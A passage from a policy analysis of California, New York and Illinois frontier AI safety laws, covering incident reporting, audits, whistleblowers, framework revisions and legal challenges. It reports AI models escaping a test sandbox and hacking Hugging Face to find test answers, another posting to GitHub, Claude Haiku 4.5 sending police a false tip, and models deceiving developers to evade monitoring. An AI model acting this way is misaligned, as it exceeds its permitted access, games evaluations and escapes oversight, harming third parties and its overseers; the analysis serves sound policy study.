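- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

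Under this definition, a model's deception of its developer is the only incident that a company must report before any harm occurs. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the company would not have to report the theft unless someone got hurt. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify either, since it injured nobody and Claude was not trying to evade Anthropic's monitoring.

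Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53, including its duty to report hacking, after lobbying by the technology industry. The final text is consistent with that report. The whistleblower section has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that leads to property damage, while the reporting section omits property damage.

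An incident report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a safety incident and a short, plain description. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the company can't postpone the deadline by drawing out its investigation. In Illinois, the company must send the report to the attorney general as well as the agency. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

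Each state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. In California and New York this applies to incident reporting, and New York would still receive copies of the federal reports. The Illinois provision covers the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires audits at least as strict as the state's.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, and Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports with other states. The public will have to rely on annual reports that combine the incidents and remove the names. Annual reporting begins on January 1, 2027, in California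 and a year later in New York, and Illinois must issue its first report by January 1, 2029. If few incidents occur in a year, officials may struggle to write anything informative without identifying the company.

### Redactions

Companies can also redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike a voluntary system card, this at least lets readers see that something is missing. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for routine comparison of the two versions. Companies could stretch the trade secrets ground furthest, since almost any unpublished test method might be useful to a competitor.

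### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outsider to examine more than the published documents. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not base payment on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety, and the company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it published. The company can require auditors to read the material on its premises and take no copies.

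The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied and describe any material deviations and the company's reasons for them. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

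The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so auditors will examine it only as far as the company's framework deals with it. They check whether the company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good, so a company with weak thresholds could pass. But an auditor who finds that a promised test never happened has to describe this in a document that the company must publish, which neither the California nor the New York law requires. The act sets a deadline for publishing the report but none for finishing it.

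California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, but it does not require frontier developers to hire them. Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit an AI company's compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting its own rules before national and international standards were settled.

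### False statements, penalties and who may sue

No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not misstate how they follow their frameworks. The ban also covers statements outside the required documents, so a blog post or an interview could violate it. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, which protects a company that tested honestly but missed a danger.

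Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum is 0.05% of a year's sales, and paying it could well cost less than delaying a launch. The laws do not define how to count violations, so a court might treat a missing report as one violation or several. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on their acts, but none of the laws takes away claims that people have under other law.

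The penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident or lies about a risk breaks the law in all three states, but it cannot be fined under these clauses. The attorney general would have to use another statute, such as a general ban on deceptive business practices.

New York has started to build its enforcement staff. Its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). By then the financial services department had opened registration for large developers, who must file an ownership statement by January 1. The statement lists the company's offices, contacts and main owners, and each registered company pays a share of the cost of administering the law. Illinois has a similar requirement, and in either state the penalty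 for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

### Whistleblowers

Because there is so little official inspection, employees may be the most likely source of evidence that a company has broken its own framework. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

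A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and may recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. California and Illinois require this channel in almost the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as an Illinois improvement on California.

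Critics object mainly to the definition of a covered employee, which covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this definition to amendments made late in the legislative session, after opponents had strongly objected to the broader protections in early drafts. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press, which published the article, that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who had been involved. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless credits the law with giving employees a secure way to report concerns and requiring companies to tell them their rights.

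"Illusion" seems too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or to a superior. A large developer's breach of its own framework is now a legal violation, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports a skipped test should have protection that did not exist when the framework was voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the general law doesn't protect people who report dangers that involve no legal violation, and that it excludes contractors, whom frontier companies often use for red-teaming.

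MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's final act omits the whistleblower provisions of earlier drafts. The institute describes the state's general whistleblower law as broader than California's in its coverage of contractors and of dangers that break no law, so workers there are not necessarily worse off. Illinois copied California's section on covered employees and added its own agency to the list of those who can receive reports. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. That act already covered employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so many of the people with the most to report probably depend on California's narrower rules.

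### One release by two companies

Suppose two companies each release a model on March 1, 2028, trained with 3×10^26 operations. One company had $2 billion in revenue in 2027 and the other had $300 million. Both are frontier developers, but only the first is a large frontier developer.

The $2 billion company must do the following:

- **California:** have a current framework on its website; publish a transparency report by March 1, with the seven basic items and the risk summaries; and send the Office of Emergency Services its summaries of risk from internal use.
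- **New York:** publish the same two documents, with the framework describing its practices in detail; send internal-use summaries to the state's AI office; and have an ownership statement on file and pay its share of the office's costs.
- **Illinois:** publish the same two documents, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form; send internal-use summaries to the emergency management agency; have an ownership statement from the past year on file and pay the fee; and hire an auditor during 2028, then publish the redacted report within 30 days of receiving it.

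The company could satisfy all three states with one framework and one system card if it followed the strictest wording in the three laws, but the deadlines for reporting incidents differ. If it learned at noon on April 3 that the model had disabled its monitoring and concealed this in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, it would have to report the incident to New York and Illinois by noon on April 6 and to California by April 18.

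The $300 million company has the same deadlines for reporting incidents and must respect its covered employees' right to report. It must also publish a transparency report in each state by March 1, but the report needs only the seven basic items. The company does not have to publish a framework, file internal-use summaries or an ownership statement, or arrange an audit. Its model took as much computing to train as its rival's and might be equally dangerous, yet its report could consist of a web address, a contact form, a date, and a few lines on languages, formats and permitted uses. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and the Illinois audit requirement begins 90 days later.

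## What California's law has brought out in its first year

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force in 2026, so California has the only record of what such a law produces. There is no clear case of a company publishing its first safety framework because the law required it, which would be the best sign of an effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had already published frameworks by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these documents nine months into the law's first year and still found twelve developers.

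One reason is that the law applies to few companies. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), only a few known models have passed or are expected to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, and all of them are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Most developers that release their weights have no duties under SB 53.

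The law led Anthropic to write a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it added to its older voluntary policy in December 2025. In it, the company promises to justify material changes within 30 days, in nearly the same words as the statute. Anthropic had revised the framework three times by July 2026. Zhu found that the company had taken the earlier versions off its website, so readers can see a list of the changes but can't check it against the old text.

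The law's effect on transparency reports is harder to judge, because the leading developers were already publishing system cards. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 but released one with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. However, the company did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, so it might have published the later card even without the law. No one seems to have checked systematically whether every covered release in 2026 came with a report on time.

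### How companies revised their frameworks

Before SB 53 began requiring companies to justify material changes, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Puzzle Over California AI Safety Rules* (2025) reported that companies might struggle to decide which changes they had to flag. Zhu's study shows how much they have left out.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the action or how firmly the company had promised it. Zhu then checked whether readers could learn about each material change from the company's own announcement or list of changes. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an announcement or list. These failed to clearly identify 64% of the 392 material changes and did not mention 30% even in general terms.

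Google DeepMind, for instance, changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while the new version refers only to "historical rates." The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Companies did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in later ones. This comparison is weak because it covers only three revisions before the law and five after, mostly by different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in both groups. Anthropic's unidentified share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. These figures provide no evidence that requiring companies to justify changes made the changes easier to find, but they don't rule out a modest effect.

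About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If the additions are included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

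Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and to check the results, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% figure is less certain than it looks. They agreed more closely with Zhu on whether a change weakened a commitment.

A company can probably satisfy SB 53 with a few paragraphs on why its approach has changed and leave readers to work out which promises it has dropped. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change that says whether each one strengthens or weakens the policy. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its voluntary policy, but did not publish one for the largest revision.

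xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes by Zhu's count, and 24 of them weakened, removed or moved a commitment. If xAI is a large frontier developer, which seems likely, SB 53 appears to have required a justification within 30 days. Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and the statute does not define a material modification. But this looks like a stronger lead for the attorney general than the one case that has attracted public attention.

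### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

That case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

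OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify it. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment.

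The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty over the release has become public since.

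The dispute is largely about how to read a sentence that OpenAI wrote. If a company can decide what its framework means in the system card for the model it is releasing, the framework will rarely stop a release. A court might not accept that, but the question has apparently not reached one. Still, in 2026 OpenAI had to publicly defend its legal position against a complaint it could have ignored in 2025.

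The Midas Project argues more broadly, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that companies tend not to keep their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so its examples do not show how often companies delayed or changed a release to keep a promise.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and it had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, got out of the test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI said they had reasoned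 that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and also went public first:

- **Before July 16:** Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days later.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the breach and described more than 17,000 automated actions.
- **Within about a week:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. One day earlier, it had disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.
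- **July 24:** Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had failed to notice the hacking for a week. Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites this report in a letter that several states sent to OpenAI on August 4.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but there is no public account of when it contacted them or what it told them.

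If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet about it, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an earlier breakout that lasted for months, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement. Those two companies may have come forward because the subject was already in the news, so it is hard to know how many incidents they would otherwise have reported.

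### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had concluded the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident clearly do not fit the intrusion, and whether the fourth does is arguable.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face intrusion |
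|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or bodily injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights; no known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) | The models attacked a company without human supervision, but the known harm was far smaller |
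| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control; no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law's exclusion for safety tests covers only tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. KQED's explanation is that OpenAI's test falls under this exclusion, but OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment and did not plan the escape. Any argument for reporting is weaker on the word "deceives," because a model can break through a technical barrier without deceiving anyone. The state's conclusion therefore seems reasonable, although the clause could be read more strictly.

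No other part of the law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The 24-hour rule applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The unreleased model did not need a transparency report, because OpenAI had not deployed it. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their laws would not have required an incident report either.

A broader definition would have informed officials but not the public, since incident reports are confidential. It would not necessarily have made disclosure faster in this case, because California allows 15 days from discovery and OpenAI seems to have gone public sooner. A broader definition would matter more when the victim doesn't notice an attack or prefers not to publicize it.

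### Proposals to extend the law

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law and had not supported SB 53 until after Governor Newsom signed it.

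The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not cover the model that posted to GitHub, or the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, because neither is known to have exposed anyone's confidential information. Calvin welcomed the request, since many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, suggesting that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for being careful with them. Both may be right. The request also came in the last days of the legislative session, when the proposal had little chance of passing.

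State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. In September, Pho reported that Wiener thought Newsom had made a mistake by choosing the narrower law over the original proposal, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly. An auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but there is no way to know.

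Newsom responded on September 18 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider broadening the definition of critical safety incidents to include the recent losses of control. It also had to consider independent checks of the documents that companies file, auditors stationed inside their laboratories, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order itself did not change what developers have to report.

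The recommendations appeared on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment among them. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit how AI is used to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

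None of these proposals had become law by late November. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. A bill that passes in 2027 might not apply until 2028, and a company could have another incident like July's before then without having to report it.

### Two views of the first year

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer and colleagues published on November 10, takes the more favorable view, calling SB 53 a "critical first step" because the evidence the law produces can inform later policies. On this view, a modest law that passed is valuable partly because New York and Illinois could copy it and California can now improve it.

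The report also identifies problems that California has to solve for the law to work. Officials must decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also need better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case shows that the current definition does not ensure this. The report discloses that several contributors have changed jobs since working on it. One is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group is at OpenAI. These moves suggest that the contributors know the subject well, but also that some have a stake in how people judge the law.

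Critics can point out that the law did not cover the most serious known incident of the year, and that the public learned of it from the victim. A watchdog group brought the first alleged violation to light, which fits the prediction by Americans for Responsible Innovation that enforcement would depend largely on outsiders.

The favorable view is more convincing about companies' safety frameworks than about the incident rules. The frameworks now have legal force in California, and outsiders have begun to hold companies to them. But most of the public evidence from 2026 consists of documents that companies were already publishing. The incident rules were supposed to bring out new facts and produced none that the public can see.

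The state may know more. There are no public figures on how many incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use the Office of Emergency Services has received. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries warned that a model might escape during testing, or whether other developers have told the state about incidents they never announced.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its reports. But it argues that companies have little incentive to mislead officials, because the reports and the published frameworks create a written record that could later be used against them. That deterrent works only if someone eventually compares the record with what happened, and SB 53 does not assign anyone to do so routinely. The paper suggests that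 companies publish redacted versions of the summaries, which would take little extra work because companies already have to write the originals.

The Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify as a critical safety incident, so California's first annual report on such incidents, due from January 1, 2027, does not have to mention it.

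## Whether federal action or the courts can undo state disclosure laws

California's plans to strengthen SB 53 depend on the state keeping its power to regulate frontier developers. Congress, or a federal agency with authority from Congress, could take that power away. A court could strike the law down for burdening interstate commerce or for forcing companies to speak in violation of the First Amendment. President Trump has ordered officials to pursue all of these routes, but he cannot cancel a state law himself.

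### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can expressly displace, or preempt, state law in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when federal rules leave no room for state ones, when a company cannot obey both, or when a state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

To preempt state disclosure laws, Congress must give private parties rights or duties. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress had given orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private parties. A law that merely told states to stop regulating AI would be open to the same objection, though Congress could probably avoid it by giving developers a federal right to operate free of certain state requirements.

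An agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) impose its accounting rules on local telephone service, which Congress had left to the states. No statute gives any agency general authority over frontier models, so an agency that wanted to displace SB 53 would have to apply a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

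A president acting alone has even less power over state law. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that executive orders, unlike statutes and regulations, do not carry the force of federal law. It expects states to argue that Congress did not intend to keep them out of AI regulation, because it has repeatedly refused to restrict them.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register, criticizes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and assigns federal officials several tasks.

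The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department's best-known challenge, against Colorado, produced no ruling. Ropes & Gray doubts whether the department can sue states on preemption grounds when there is no federal AI scheme to protect. Companies more often raise preemption as a defense after a state or an injured person has sued them.

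The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that might violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information, and opponents of SB 53 could try to argue that it does. States on the list would lose access to leftover money from a federal broadband program. The order also told agencies to consider withholding other discretionary grants unless states agreed not to enforce the listed laws. A state that refused would lose money, but its law would remain in force.

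Once Commerce had published the list, the FCC would have 90 days to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order most directly threatens SB 53, but it is unclear whether the FCC ever began. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, November 29, 2026) reviews a year of federal attempts to override state laws and mentions neither a finished Commerce list nor an FCC proceeding.

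The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also missed its March deadline, but on July 1 it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, the FTC would treat some distortions of AI output as deceptive under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Trump's order had required the commission to explain how that law preempts state rules that make models alter "truthful outputs" (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as its example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

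EFF (2026), a digital rights group, replied that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. EPIC, a privacy group, made the same objection. Even if the commission is right about Colorado, its theory would hardly affect SB 53, because a company can publish a safety framework and report an incident without changing what its model tells users. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

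Finally, the order called for draft legislation for Congress. The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026, and again asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The order had ruled out proposals to preempt certain lawful state measures, including those on child safety and state purchasing, but it did not give frontier safety laws the same protection.

### Effects beyond a state's borders

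The order also claims that states are regulating beyond their borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not interfere with it too much, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts usually strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. For other laws, they ask whether the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

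The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the court dismissed the challenge by five votes to four. The four dissenters would have let the producers try to prove that the law's burden on interstate commerce was excessive.

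SB 53 is easier to defend than the pork law. It does not favor Californian companies, and some of the companies it burdens most, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have their headquarters in the state. Publishing a report also costs much less than rebuilding barns. After *Ross*, an effect outside the state is not enough to defeat a law, so a developer's objection that anything it posts for Californians is visible everywhere would not be enough by itself.

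### When the state may make a company speak

The First Amendment is the more serious threat to disclosure laws, and it binds Congress as well as the states. A law that makes a company publish information compels speech, so its fate often depends on which of three tests a judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The state has to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely succeeds.
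- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

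Until recently, courts usually reviewed factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*. That became less certain after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a challenge to a California law that required clinics to tell patients about services that included abortion. The Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centers that opposed abortion, holding that abortion was a controversial topic. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how companies now use the same argument in cases unrelated to abortion, including challenges to cancer warnings on which scientists disagree.

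In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the state had chosen politically charged categories and made companies take positions on them. But they suggested that a state could require a company to publish the moderation policies it already had.

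The Ninth Circuit has been more favorable to requirements to disclose plain economic facts. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it ruled that Oregon's required reports on drug prices were commercial speech, but did not decide which of the two less demanding tests applied.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major test of these rules in AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal information. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and also covers models released since 2022 (PPC Land, 2026).

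xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets of no value to consumers and was an indirect attempt to influence what its models say. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on March 4, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about how the industry develops models.

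The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the training data summaries it requires help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might care whether a model was trained on medical data. He found nothing in the law that was meant to influence the views a model expresses.

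Bernal was inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial, but he thought *Zauderer* applied mainly to misleading advertising, so he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test. Under that test, he wrote, xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. The state still has to show that the summaries are useful enough to consumers to justify requiring them.

xAI appealed. California calls the required information "classic commercial speech" in its brief, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief in which the institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argues that laws requiring accurate information about products deserve relaxed review. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court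 had not published a ruling ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling will not settle whether SB 53 is valid, because xAI is challenging AB 2013 only as it applies to xAI, and the appeal concerns a temporary order. The laws also differ in that a training-data summary describes what a company has already done, while SB 53 disclosures concern dangers that may never materialize. But if the court decides that even training-data summaries are not commercial speech, SB 53 will be much harder to defend. Federal courts in New York and Illinois are in other circuits and would not have to follow the ruling.

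### A climate ruling that bears on SB 53

A decision on climate disclosure may be a better guide. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that require large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and the risks that climate change poses to their business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains which requirements the court left in place.

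Companies must report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which the requirement survived. It applied strict scrutiny to the reporting of suppliers' and customers' emissions, because those figures concern other people's conduct and companies would often have to estimate them. It also applied strict scrutiny to the climate-risk reports, which require companies to predict uncertain events and make value judgments on a politically contested subject. The state will probably lose on both. These findings are preliminary too, and the case has gone back to the trial court.

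SB 53 contains duties that resemble both the emissions figures and the risk reports:

| Duty in SB 53 | Nearest comparison | Likely strength in court |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses and other basic facts | A company's own emissions | Strong |
| Publication of the safety framework | Existing moderation policies in *X Corp.* | Fairly strong, but the state prescribes the topics |
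| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Climate-risk reports | Weakest |

The comparison with climate risk is imperfect because SB 53 lets a company choose its own danger thresholds and summarize assessments of its own product, without having to adopt the state's opinion on how dangerous AI is. California could also argue that customers want to know whether a model might help someone attack them, which would tie the summaries to a commercial transaction. A developer could answer that experts disagree sharply about catastrophic risk and that the state's definition of it makes developers discuss dangers they consider far-fetched.

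Courts might block requirements to report only to officials, even if the reports stay confidential. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that companies assess the risks their online products pose to children, even though the state had to keep those assessments confidential. Requirements to report incidents seem safer, because those reports mostly describe events that have already happened.

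Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to tie them to a product where possible. For frontier models, that would favor test results over general conclusions about risk. For example, a law could require a company to publish how often a model broke into a simulated network and let readers judge how worrying that is. Outsiders would learn more from such results than from SB 53's summaries, and the requirement might also be easier to defend in court, though companies would object on trade-secret and security grounds.

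The court in the climate case also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies write about them. By the same reasoning, a state might more easily defend a requirement to test models than one to publish opinions about their risks.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems, such as unfairly turning down job applicants. xAI sued to block the act in *xAI v. Weiser*, and the Justice Department joined the challenge. No court ruled on whether the act was valid. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to consumers. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

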